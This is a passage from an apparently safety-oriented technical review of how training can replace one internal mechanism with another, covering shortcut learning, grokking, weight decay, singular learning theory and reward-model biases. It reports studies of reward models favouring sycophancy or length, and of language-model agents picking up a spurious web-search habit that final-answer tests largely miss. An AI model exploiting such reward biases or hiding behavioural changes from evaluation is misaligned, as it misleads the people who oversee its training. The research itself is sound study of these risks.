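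A probe's success may not show that training produced the feature. Shah and colleagues cite earlier work in which some features could be partly decoded from untrained networks. Probing an untrained network is therefore a useful control.

A network can use a feature even if it errs whenever that feature conflicts with a shortcut. On Waterbirds, the grey backgrounds show that bird features affected the output, although the background often outweighed them. In the stacked images, scrambling the lower half, which contained the car or truck, changed nothing, so the vehicle had no measurable effect. This difference matters for a mechanism swap because a modest change in the features' strengths can reverse some answers if both already affect the output, whereas an unused feature first needs a connection to the output.

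To show that a network uses a feature, researchers have to alter either the feature in the input, as Shah and colleagues did, or the network itself, and see whether the output changes.

### Earlier abilities under fine-tuning

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, used probes and changes to the network to examine how fine-tuning affects an ability learned earlier. They trained small transformers on several tasks, including counting how often a given letter occurs in a string, then fine-tuned them only to count b's. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had one more b than a, so a network could answer correctly by counting the a's and adding one.

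Networks that had rarely practised counting b's took this shortcut and no longer counted a's well when asked to. But probes could still read the number of a's from their internal states. When the researchers removed between 5 and 15 neurons from networks fine-tuned with a small learning rate, accuracy at counting a's recovered and accuracy on the new task fell. Jain and colleagues call such a small, local change a wrapper around the earlier ability. The probe result and the removal support each other, because the old count could be read from the network and could determine its output again.

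The team found a weaker version of this in models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned models to stop writing plot twists and then trained them to write twists again. After one of the fine-tuning methods, 12 per cent of stories had a twist, the same share as for a control model that had never seen twists in its original training. After 30 steps of the new training, the share was 56 per cent for the fine-tuned model and 31 per cent for the control, so some of the fine-tuned model's earlier ability had probably survived. Larger learning rates altered the earlier abilities more, so fine-tuning does not always leave them intact.

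### Shortcuts in reward models and language-model agents

Shortcuts also affect the training of current language models. Developers often use a reward model, a network that scores answers, to decide which behaviour to reinforce. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models with pairs of right and wrong answers. When the right answer began with a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy in choosing it fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. An older model favoured long answers to maths problems. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to remove that preference, penalised length instead and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one.

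Fein and colleagues then found the direction in each model's internal state that separated hesitant answers from direct ones, and removed the state's component along it. This reduced the penalty for hesitation, which is evidence that the models used this feature and did not merely represent it. The same method worked for length but was much less effective against sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user.

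Core and shortcut features are harder to distinguish in reward models than in Waterbirds. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that part of the link between length and reward reflects real content, since a more detailed answer can be more helpful. It also cites a finding by Beigi and colleagues that a language model trained to exploit either length or sycophancy became more prone to the other.

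A shortcut can also change what a system does without much effect on its final answers. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems, and the agents could search the web or run code. In one run, every factual question began with a tag resembling a web-index label. On school maths problems, the trained agent searched the web 40.1 per cent of the time when the tag was present and 0.9 per cent when it was absent. Its accuracy was 83.0 per cent with the tag and 84.4 per cent without it, so a test of final answers alone would have largely missed the change in behaviour.

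The shortcut appeared for web search, which the agents learned to use well, but not for code, where they made little progress. Yang and colleagues infer that becoming competent with a tool makes such shortcuts possible. The effect also depended on the cue's wording, since tags suggesting code raised needless searches on the factual questions by at most 3.5 percentage points. A penalty for each unnecessary tool call almost eliminated the effect.

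### Whether longer training reduces reliance on shortcuts

Longer training can move a network towards either the shortcut or the core feature, depending largely on whether the data contain exceptions to the shortcut. In the work of Qiu and colleagues, the data contained exceptions throughout training, and the networks moved towards the core feature. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports the reverse for image classifiers first trained on pictures in which texture was a poor guide to the label. After that training, they followed texture on 6.8 per cent of test images where texture and object conflicted. After one pass through new data in which texture was highly predictive, they followed it 82.7 per cent of the time, and after 48 passes almost always. Their accuracy on the conflicting images was only 30.5 per cent before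 the new data, so the core feature was already weak.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models on increasing numbers of cases designed to defeat shortcuts. The models improved on kinds of shortcut they had not seen but got worse on ordinary images.

In both the Qiu and the texture experiments, the data favoured the feature that gained influence. The weighting of features can also change late in training while the data stay the same. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) re-examined a case of grokking in a network trained to recognise handwritten digits. The network's features had been getting worse before the late jump in test accuracy, and the paper attributes the apparent late improvement to the last layer. The effect occurred only with unusually large initial weights and a small training sample, and it disappeared under standard training.

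## Grokking as a change from memorised answers to a general rule

Grokking is the best-understood case in which training replaces one mechanism with another while accuracy on the training sample stays perfect. The network at first stores the answers to the training examples, and later computes them with a rule that also works on unseen examples.

### The original finding

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in tables of mathematical operations. Many of the tables used modular arithmetic. Modulo 97, for example, the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again at 0. The network received each number as an unrelated symbol, so it could learn only from the equations how the numbers relate. The researchers trained it on equations picked at random from each table and tested it on the rest.

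The network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97 and got nearly all of those equations right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until about step 100,000 and became nearly perfect only close to step 1,000,000.

The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. When networks trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the equations in a table of permutations, each 1 per cent cut in training data increased the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. With larger samples, training and test accuracy tended to rise together. Weight decay more than halved the data the network needed to generalise, compared with most other changes to the training procedure. For one formula, x³ + xy² + y, networks memorised the sample but did not generalise within the allotted time, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table.

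### Two ways to add modulo 113

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out what a one-layer transformer had learned about addition modulo 113. It was trained on about 3,830 pairs of numbers, 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. A network can fit the training pairs by storing each answer separately, but the stored answers don't help with the remaining pairs.

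The general solution turns addition into rotation. The network represents a number a by the cosine and sine of the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It then combines the two numbers with standard identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb).

Adding a full turn doesn't change an angle, so the sum wraps around automatically. For example, 60 + 70 = 130 gives the same angle as 17, the right answer modulo 113. The network then scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only for the right answer.

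With a single frequency, the closest wrong answers would score cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores. Different wrong answers score nearly as high as the right answer at different frequencies, so the sum separates the right answer from the wrong ones more clearly.

Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by deleting parts of the network's output. Deleting any one of the five frequencies raised the loss significantly, and deleting everything except these five lowered it by 70 per cent. The network therefore relied on the rotation method, and the rest of its output slightly hindered it.

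### Progress measures

Because the researchers knew the final mechanism, they could look for it at earlier checkpoints. They defined two progress measures, which are quantities that change smoothly before a sudden change in performance and are causally linked to it. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output, and measures how well the rotation method works alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sample when the five frequencies are missing, and measures how well the network does without that method.

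| Epochs (passes through the training sample) | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Low and flat | High and flat | Rises | Starts to fall |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

In the first phase, the network memorised the training pairs. In the second, its answers to those pairs depended increasingly on rotation, although training and test loss did not change. In the third, weight decay removed the memorised components and the network began to answer unseen pairs correctly.

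The change therefore appeared in the held-out test scores about 8,000 epochs after it began. During that time the general mechanism was growing inside the network but did not yet improve its answers to unseen pairs, so the scores gave no sign of the coming jump.

### Circuit efficiency

Memorised answers and the general rule both get every training pair right, so accuracy on the training sample can't explain why a network changes from one to the other. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that weight decay causes the change. They use "circuit" to mean an internal mechanism that maps inputs to logits, the network's raw scores for each possible answer.

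Once the network gets every training answer right, it can still lower its loss by using larger weights to raise the right answer's logit relative to the others. But weight decay adds a penalty of α·P²/2, where P is the overall size of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) and α sets the penalty's strength. Training settles where increasing P further would raise the penalty by as much as it lowers the loss.

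A circuit is more efficient if it produces larger logits from weights of the same size. Suppose the memorising circuit needs weights of size 30 to reach a given confidence, while the general circuit needs only 20. The penalties, leaving out α, are 450 and 200. Training can lower the total loss by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorising one, while the answers to the training examples stay correct throughout.

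This produces a delayed jump in test performance only if the general circuit also takes longer to learn. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two fixed tables of answers, one general and one memorised, and let training adjust the strength of each. The delay appeared when the general table was both more efficient and slower to learn. Test performance never improved when the general table was less efficient than the memorised one, and it improved immediately when both were equally quick to learn.

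Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, compared how quickly transformers memorise and generalise when learning modular division. They timed memorisation on random answers, which no rule can predict, and generalisation on the real ones. Small transformers generalised without delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorise the sample. Larger ones memorised faster, and the size at which grokking became consistent correlated with the size at which the two times were equal. Memorisation took about 12.1·e^(11.1f) epochs, where f is the fraction of the network's capacity that the sample would fill, or about 3,100 epochs at f = 0.5 and 37 at f = 0.1.

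The relative efficiency of the two circuits should also depend on the amount of data. A general circuit already gives the right answer to a new training example, so it does not need larger weights, but a memorising circuit has to store another answer. The memorising circuit should therefore be more efficient when there are very few examples, and the general circuit should be more efficient beyond some critical dataset size.

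To test this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, so that they could only memorise, and others on enough data for the general circuit to dominate. As the training set grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to produce the same logit, while the generalising networks did not. Both results varied considerably with the random seed.

The explanation is incomplete, because grokking occurred without weight decay in the division experiment by Power and colleagues described above. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of the weights, may favour the general circuit in a similar way, but they did not test this. However, networks that Nanda and colleagues trained without weight decay or a similar pressure did not grok.

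### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

If efficiency drives the change, reducing the data should reverse it. Varma and colleagues trained a network on the full dataset until its test accuracy reached 100 per cent, then continued training on a small subset. When the subset was below a certain size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking. As they had predicted, the threshold was sharp and did not depend on the strength of weight decay, since changing it does not change which circuit is more efficient.

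Ungrokking is stronger evidence than the original jump that the pressure on the weights can determine which mechanism a network uses. Ordinary forgetting usually involves training on something new, but here the researchers added no new examples and changed no answers. The general rule still fitted everything in the training sample, yet the network went back to memorising.

The theory also allowed for semi-grokking, in which the two circuits are about equally efficient and the network ends up with a mixture of both. Varma and colleagues ran ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. At least six of the 200 runs ended with clearly middling test accuracy, and one run shown in detail reached 83 per cent. Many others stayed at a middling level for millions of epochs before generalising fully. The researchers guess that many of the six would also have generalised fully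 with longer training, so semi-grokking may more often be a slow stage of grokking than a final state.

A more recent finding is harder to explain by efficiency alone. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained networks on modular addition and on a small set of handwritten digits far beyond the usual stopping point. After the networks had generalised, further training alone made their test accuracy fall back to chance while training accuracy stayed perfect.

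### Leaving the sample and leaving the distribution

In modular addition, the training distribution covers all 12,769 pairs, so no pair is off-distribution. The memorised and general solutions agree on the 30 per cent of pairs in the training sample and disagree on most of the rest. Ordinary testing would miss a swap only if the old and new mechanisms agreed on nearly all of the distribution. Grokking therefore shows that training can replace a mechanism while training accuracy stays constant, but a held-out test detects the replacement once it is complete. Structural grokking is closer to a hidden swap because only off-distribution inputs reveal the change.

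Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, tested two kinds of unfamiliar input separately. They trained transformers on made-up facts of the form "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", along with questions that combine two facts, such as when Barack's wife was born. They left 5 per cent of the facts out of the combined questions, so the network learned these only individually. They then used new combinations of the other facts to test generalisation to unseen examples from the training distribution, and combinations of the reserved facts to test generalisation outside it.

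The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. At that point, its accuracy on new combinations of ordinary facts was at most 9.2 per cent, and it became almost perfect only after about 50 times as many steps. Accuracy on combinations of reserved facts did not improve, even after 2 million steps. Grokking therefore changed the network's answers on-distribution without fixing its off-distribution failures, which is the reverse of a hidden swap.

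Wang and colleagues traced the failure to where the network stores its facts. After grokking, the lower layers look up the first fact ("Michelle") and the upper layers look up the second ("1964"). The upper layers hold a second copy of a fact only if training questions used it as the second fact, and they never used the reserved facts that way. The network did generalise off-distribution on a different task, comparing the attributes of two items. A general rule learned through grokking can therefore still be limited by the training distribution.

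The same experiment refines the idea of a critical dataset size by showing that the relative delay before generalisation depended on the composition of the data rather than its total size. If training contains φ combined facts for each single fact, a memorising network stores 1 + φ items per single fact (8.2 at φ = 7.2), while the general one stores at most 2. Raising φ made the network generalise sooner. Enlarging the dataset at constant φ did not change the relative delay, because it leaves the relative efficiency of the two solutions unchanged.

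Carvalho, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking Explained*, attribute grokking to a distribution shift between training and test data, and regard small samples as one convenient way to cause that shift. In their synthetic datasets, each class had several subclasses. Making some subclasses rare in training produced grokking, but removing them entirely prevented it. The network apparently needed at least a few examples of each subclass.

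Grokking, the late jump in performance on held-out examples, also depends partly on which examples the experimenters hold out. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) split a modular arithmetic table in a way that preserved its symmetry, and performance on the held-out part never recovered.

### Jumps without a change of algorithm

A sudden rise in test accuracy does not by itself show that a network has changed mechanism. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) reports the same kind of delayed jump in a model that only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. A "student" model learned to copy a "teacher" of the same form, and an answer counted as correct if its error was below a fixed threshold.

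Training reduces the difference between student and teacher fastest along the directions in which the training inputs vary most. Directions with little variation hardly affect the training loss, but they count fully towards the loss on new inputs. Late in training, the loss on new inputs is therefore about 1/(1 − √λ)² times the training loss, where λ is the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples. At λ = 0.9 the factor is about 380. Both losses fall smoothly, but the training loss falls below the threshold long before the loss on new inputs does, and each accuracy rises sharply when its loss crosses the threshold.

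The student does the same kind of calculation before and after that moment, and its weights move steadily closer to the teacher's throughout. Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking in this setting is an artefact of how accuracy is defined.

This objection does not undermine the evidence from modular addition, which does not depend on the jump. Excluded loss rose while training loss stayed flat, so the network's answers to the same training pairs had come to rely on components they had not needed before. Nanda and colleagues agree that the internal change was gradual. *Two Speeds of Learning* traced one apparent case of grokking on handwritten digits to the last layer. It also reports that in modular addition and two other mathematical tasks, the internal features improved slowly and steadily well before the jump.

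Networks with similar grokking curves can also use different mechanisms. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* by He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), transformers that reuse the same weights in several layers learned combined facts like those of Wang and colleagues. Some networks recovered the intermediate answer ("Michelle") in their middle layers. Others, trained with extra questions that used the reserved facts only in second position, showed the same late rise in accuracy but did not recover the intermediate answer. When the researchers then taught both kinds of network new facts, the second kind memorised them but could not combine them with old ones.

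### Grokking in language-model pretraining

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict text and usually sees each passage about once. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that test performance in large-scale training normally follows training performance closely, so a long delay between memorising and generalising would be surprising in pretraining.

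Li, Fan and Zhou (2026), in *Grokking in Pretraining?*, looked for delays between memorising training passages and answering similar questions in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a model with 7 billion parameters that sends each input through a selection of sub-networks called experts. They counted a passage as memorised once its loss was low and stable, and matched groups of passages to similar benchmark questions. The model memorised some mathematical passages by step 5,000 and answered the matching questions reliably from step 125,000. For passages memorised by step 370,000, it answered the matching questions reliably from step 855,000. The delay therefore differed between groups, and the model did not improve on all the questions at once.

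After the loss on memorised passages had levelled off, OLMoE sent related passages through increasingly similar sequences of experts. This is evidence that a model of practical size can reorganise internally while its loss stays flat. The evidence for delayed jumps in benchmark accuracy is weaker. The researchers grouped the benchmark questions by the checkpoint from which the model answered them reliably, so the grouping itself partly produces a late rise within each group. They also fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that this fine-tuning makes it unclear whether the pattern comes from pretraining alone.

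Muckatira and colleagues trained much smaller models, with 35 to 130 million parameters, and tested whether they gave a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in pairs such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert". The researchers split the pairs by whether the key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text. On five kinds of grammar, the main model reached 80 per cent accuracy on pairs with seen phrases 100 to 900 training steps before it did on pairs with unseen ones. A sixth kind that met their initial criteria showed no lag.

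Random groupings of the same sizes did not reproduce the lag. But phrases that occur word for word in ordinary text probably also contain more common words, which a random grouping does not control for. The training data may also have included other sentences that follow the same grammatical rule, in which case the second group was not wholly unfamiliar. The result is good evidence that the model learns familiar phrases before general grammar. But the overall training loss was still falling throughout the lag, so unlike the experiments on modular addition, the result does not isolate a change of mechanism after training performance has stopped improving.

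## Why training can replace a mechanism while the loss barely moves

The loss is only one influence on a network's weights. If two mechanisms fit the training data equally well, weight decay, random variation between training steps or a small change in the data can still favour one of them. This can happen in a network with as few as two weights.

### A swap in a two-weight network

Suppose a network's output is w₁·s + w₂·c. The shape s is 1 for a circle and −1 for a square, and the colour c is 3 for red and −3 for blue. A positive output means A and a negative one means B. In training, circles are always red and squares are always blue, so c = 3s and the output is (w₁ + 3w₂)·s. All weights with w₁ + 3w₂ = 2 therefore give the same outputs on the training data, but they can classify a blue circle differently.

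| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Squared size, w₁² + w₂² | Output for a red circle | Output for a blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 1/3) | 1.11 | 2 | 0 |
| (0.2, 0.6) | 0.4 | 2 | −1.6 |

The first network uses only shape, and the last relies mainly on colour. Weight decay favours the last because its squared weight norm is a tenth of the first's. No weights with a smaller norm fit the data.

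Suppose the target outputs are 2 and −2, the loss is half the squared error, the learning rate is 0.1 and the weight-decay strength is 0.01. If the weights start at (2, 0), the output for a red circle settles at 1.998 within a few steps and stays there. The loss gradient can move the weights only in the direction that changes w₁ + 3w₂ fastest, so it does not counteract weight decay along the line where that sum is constant. Each step moves the weights 0.1 per cent of the remaining distance towards the smallest weights on that line. After about 810 steps, the output for a blue circle turns negative and the answer changes from A to B, though the training loss is the same as it was after the first few steps.

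Weight decay favours colour here because its input values are three times as large, so colour needs a smaller weight to have the same effect. A network that starts with colour alone, at (0, 2/3), drifts to the same final weights without changing any of its answers. Weight decay therefore causes a swap only if the network first learned the mechanism that needs larger weights. Networks often learn the more available feature first, and in that case there may be no swap.

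Musat (2025, *The Geometry of Grokking*) trained a model of the same form on a single sum, 1 + 1 = 2. Within about ten steps, its weights were near (0, 2), which fits the sum by doubling the second number and ignoring the first. Over the next few hundred steps, the weights drifted to about (1, 1), which lets the model add any two numbers correctly. This drift improved the model's answers to new inputs, but drift in the example above would make the network's answers worse if the designer wanted it to sort shapes.

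Musat also proves a more general result for smooth networks with very small weight decay. Near the set of weights that fit the data perfectly, the loss gradient is almost at right angles to that set, so the loss holds the network near the set while weight decay moves it along. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) prove a similar result in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, in which the drift takes time inversely proportional to the strength of weight decay. They point out that smaller weights do not guarantee better answers to new inputs. Their proof also excludes many ordinary classifiers, because when a network can separate the classes perfectly, its weights would grow for ever without weight decay.

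### Low-loss paths between mechanisms

The solutions in the two-weight network lie on a straight line. Larger networks also have connected sets of good solutions, though their shape is harder to describe. Two trained networks are mode connected if a continuous path of weight settings joins them without the loss rising along the way. Lubana and colleagues asked whether such paths also join networks that use different mechanisms.

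Lubana and colleagues test whether two networks are mechanistically similar by comparing the input changes that leave each network's loss unaffected. The test treats attributes such as an object's shape and its background as independent. The researchers show that if neither of two changes raises a network's loss, making both changes does not raise it either, so experimenters can test one attribute at a time instead of every combination.

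A low-loss path always exists between two networks with different mechanisms if they have enough spare weights. The researchers looked for such paths between their networks trained on photographs with the box that indicated the class and those trained on photographs without it. They found curved low-loss paths but no straight ones, even after reordering one network's hidden units to match the other's. Only the network at one end of each curve relies on the box, so the mechanism must change somewhere along the curve, although the loss on familiar photographs stays low.

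Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks with no straight low-loss path between them must use different mechanisms. They prove this for a simplified network with one hidden layer, and the clusters of BERT runs described earlier are consistent with it. The converse does not always hold, since a straight low-loss path joins the shape and colour solutions in the two-weight network. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions but consider them mainly theoretical.

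A low-loss path shows that no barrier prevents a swap, but not that training will follow the path, because a flat loss provides no push along it and many other directions may be just as flat. The researchers also knew both ends of the path in advance, whereas ordinary training has no second network as a target. Their curve was (1 − t)²·θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)·θ₁₂ + t²·θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two networks and t runs from 0 to 1. They trained θ₁₂, the point that bends the curve, to keep the loss low along the path.

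Fine-tuning can leave a mechanism in place even when the new data make it useless. Lubana and colleagues trained networks on photographs, 60 per cent of which contained a box that indicated the class, then fine-tuned them on 2,500 photographs without the box. With a small learning rate, the fine-tuned networks scored 75.8 per cent on photographs without a box. But when the researchers restored the box and replaced the rest of the picture with one from a random class, the networks still chose the class indicated by the box 90.1 per cent of the time. Because the box never appeared during fine-tuning, relying on it never increased the loss, so nothing in the training pushed the networks to stop.

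Larger learning rates could change the mechanism, and when they did, a loss barrier appeared on the straight path between the old and new weights. The researchers also designed a fine-tuning method that deliberately creates such a barrier and trains the network to respond to photographs the same way with and without the box. The method reduced the 90.1 per cent to 8.75 per cent, about the level of chance, and accuracy on photographs without a box was 74.1 per cent.

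A summary of the route training takes can leave out small weight changes that matter for generalisation. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, tracked some of the weights of small transformers as they learned modular arithmetic. Between 68 and 83 per cent of the variation in these weights lay along a single direction. Yet suppressing the part of the updates that pointed away from the main directions prevented the networks from generalising.

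### The local learning coefficient

Weight decay favours small weights. Singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's mathematical framework, gives a different reason why learning might prefer one solution over another, based on how many nearby weight settings work almost as well.

Near a solution, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε shrinks, where λ is the local learning coefficient. For example, if the loss depends on a single weight w and equals w² near the solution, the settings within 0.0001 of the minimum cover a width of 0.02, and λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, they cover a width of 0.2, and λ is 1/4. A lower coefficient means that more of the nearby settings have close to the minimum loss, and in the theory such a solution is simpler. The coefficient is d/2 for a statistical model whose d parameters all affect the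 output independently, but it can be much lower for a neural network, because many changes to the network's weights don't affect its output.

The theory concerns Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every weight setting and updates these probabilities as it sees examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use it to compare a simple solution with a more accurate but more complex one. After n examples, the log-odds in favour of the simple solution are approximately

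Δλ·log n − Δℓ·n,

where Δλ is how much lower its coefficient is, Δℓ is how much higher its loss is, and log is the natural logarithm. The first term grows more slowly than the second, so the accurate solution eventually wins. The crossover comes when

n / log n = Δλ / Δℓ.

If the coefficients differ by 10 and the losses by 0.01, the right-hand side is 1,000 and the crossover is at about 9,100 examples. The odds shift abruptly around that point, from about 19,000 to 1 in favour of the simple solution at 8,000 examples to about 2,700 to 1 in favour of the accurate one at 10,000. A loss difference of 0.01 could be hard to notice in a test of accuracy, so even a swap that lowers the loss might appear to leave performance unchanged.

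If the losses are equal, the second term disappears and the log-odds are Δλ·log n. This is positive for every n above 1 and grows with n, so the simpler solution is favoured at every sample size. If the coefficients differ by 10, the odds are n^10 to 1 in favour of the simpler solution. This calculation leaves out smaller terms, which can matter when n is small. A swap at equal loss would have to go from the complex solution to the simpler one, so training would have to reach the complex one first.

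The local learning coefficient cannot explain the swap in the two-weight network. The network's loss depends only on w₁ + 3w₂, so the coefficient is 1/2 everywhere on the line of solutions. In Bayesian terms, weight decay acts as a prior, a preference set before any data arrive. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) note in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* that the prior's contribution to the comparison between mechanisms does not grow with the amount of data, n. A mechanism can therefore have the advantage of small weights without that of a low coefficient, or the reverse.

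### Changes in the data mix

Changing the training data can favour a mechanism in two ways. Adding red squares labelled B raises the colour rule's loss, and an ordinary test with enough red squares would detect a network that still followed colour. Adding examples on which both rules agree leaves their losses equal but can still change their coefficients.

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tested the second possibility on small transformers that judged whether sequences of brackets were correctly nested, as in (()()). The training data left out sequences such as ))((, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are incorrectly nested. A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two numbers. Testing it on the left-out sequences shows which rule it uses, because only the nesting rule rejects them.

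The researchers measured how individual training examples affected each solution's coefficient. They then created two kinds of extra examples and trained 100 new networks on each version of the data.

| Training data | Mean accuracy on the left-out sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0 per cent |
| With added "almost nested" sequences | 0.4 per cent |
| With added "almost equal" sequences | 49.7 per cent |

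An "almost nested" sequence is a correct one with two extra closing brackets at the end. Both rules reject it. As predicted, adding such sequences raised the coefficient of the nesting solution, barely affected that of the counting solution, and led all 100 networks to learn to count.

The second intervention worked for a different reason than Wang and Murfet expected. They chose the "almost equal" sequences to raise the counting solution's coefficient. Both solutions' coefficients fell instead, but the nesting solution's fell further, so the relative advantage still shifted as intended. They suggest that their method, which assumes very small changes to the data, may be unreliable for larger ones.

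This is strong evidence that examples that do not distinguish between two rules can affect which one a network learns. It is less direct evidence about swaps, because the researchers trained new networks from scratch on each dataset instead of turning a network that already checked the nesting into one that counted.

### Noise in the training steps

Each step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses only a batch of examples, so its direction differs somewhat from the one that would lower the average loss fastest. This difference is called gradient noise. *Learning the identity* (2026) isolates its effect in a model whose output is w₂·w₁·x. The target is x plus random noise, so the average loss is lowest wherever w₁·w₂ = 1. Training without gradient noise would stop at the first such point it reached, but gradient noise makes the weights drift along the curve of solutions until they reach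 (1, 1) or (−1, −1).

The noise varies along the curve. The random part of the gradient for w₁ is proportional to w₂, and the random part for w₂ is proportional to w₁, so the total variance is proportional to w₁² + w₂². This sum is 4.25 at (2, 0.5) and 2 at (1, 1), and the weights settle where the variance is smallest. Every point on the curve outputs x for every input x, so the drift towards that point never changes the model's behaviour.

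Gradient noise also does not always move the weights along a set of solutions. In the two-weight network, every training example pushes the weights at right angles to the line of solutions, so gradient noise alone could never turn the shape network into the colour network. In the product model, noise causes drift because the answers contain random errors that the model cannot fit. If the model fitted every example exactly, each example's gradient would be zero and the drift would stop.

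Noise can have larger effects in networks with many separate valleys of low loss. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, found that training repeatedly escaped sharp valleys and moved to flatter ones before settling. Stronger noise prolonged this period and made training more likely to end in a flat valley. If so, noise should cause fewer swaps late in training. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) describes a slower movement towards flatter solutions after training has reached a connected set of solutions. Neither result shows that the flatter solution uses the intended feature.

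### Bayesian predictions and gradient training

The crossover condition is a result about Bayesian learning, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) emphasises that the theory does not hold exactly for SGD. A Bayesian learner compares all weight settings at once. Gradient training starts at one point and moves in small steps, so it may never reach the solution the theory favours.

The two kinds of learning also differ in their noise. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) cites a finding that gradient noise can move networks without nonlinear units to simpler weight matrices but not back to more complex ones. The unstructured noise of a Langevin process, a standard way to sample from a Bayesian distribution, can move them in either direction.

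Another difficulty is that n in the theory is the number of examples, but a swap happens as the number of training steps grows, often with a fixed sample. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suggest that later steps may behave like larger values of n, and cite transformers trained on in-context regression, which approach a simpler solution before a more complex one. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, warn against treating sample size as training time. In their view, the theory predicts which solution is preferable, but not when or whether training will move to it.

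Cullen and colleagues tested the theory on modular addition with 100 random seeds. The local learning coefficient, which they estimated from the training sample alone, rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen pairs increased, while training accuracy hardly changed. The theory would predict this if the network moved from a complex memorising solution to a simpler general one. This explanation differs from the one based on circuit efficiency.

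The measurements are better evidence for this than the paper's formulas. For modulus p and K hidden units, the formulas give a coefficient of K(3p − 1)/2 for the general solution and at most pK/2 for memorising, though the second figure treats the first layer as fixed. The general solution was expected to have the lower coefficient, and the formulas would agree only if the trained network in effect used less than about a third of its units.

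In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, Elliott and colleagues derived the same crossover condition using regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward, instead of loss. They tested its implications on a simulated mouse looking for cheese in an 11-by-11 grid, with the cheese in the top left corner more often than anywhere else. The mouse first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner and took the cheese if it was on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. Across 25 runs, the mean coefficients in these three stages were about 28, 126 and 329. This order fits the prediction that training moves from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones. Regret fell sharply at each transition, so these changes were visible in the training scores.

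In the final stage of every run, the coefficient gradually fell again, but the mouse's behaviour did not change significantly. The grid allows only 14,520 arrangements of mouse and cheese, so the researchers could check the behaviour in all of them and establish that the network had reorganised internally without swapping mechanisms. If a network had too many possible inputs to check, a falling coefficient alone would not show which of the two had happened.

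## Competing grammar rules that switch during training

The simulated mouse's network reorganised internally while its behaviour stayed the same. By contrast, small language models trained on two grammar tasks completely change their answers to an unfamiliar kind of sentence, sometimes several times in one training run, while their scores on familiar sentences stay perfect.

### Question formation and tense inflection

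In question formation, a network turns a statement into a yes-or-no question by moving an auxiliary (a helper verb such as "does") to the front. In tense inflection, it puts a past-tense sentence into the present and must choose a singular or plural verb. Each task has a linear rule, based only on word order, and a hierarchical rule, based on grammatical structure. For questions, the linear rule moves the first auxiliary, while the hierarchical rule moves the main clause's auxiliary. For tense, the linear rule makes the verb agree with the most recent noun, while the hierarchical rule makes it agree with its subject.

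| Input | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule |
|---|---|---|
| The cat does chase the birds that do sing. | Does the cat chase the birds that do sing? | The same |
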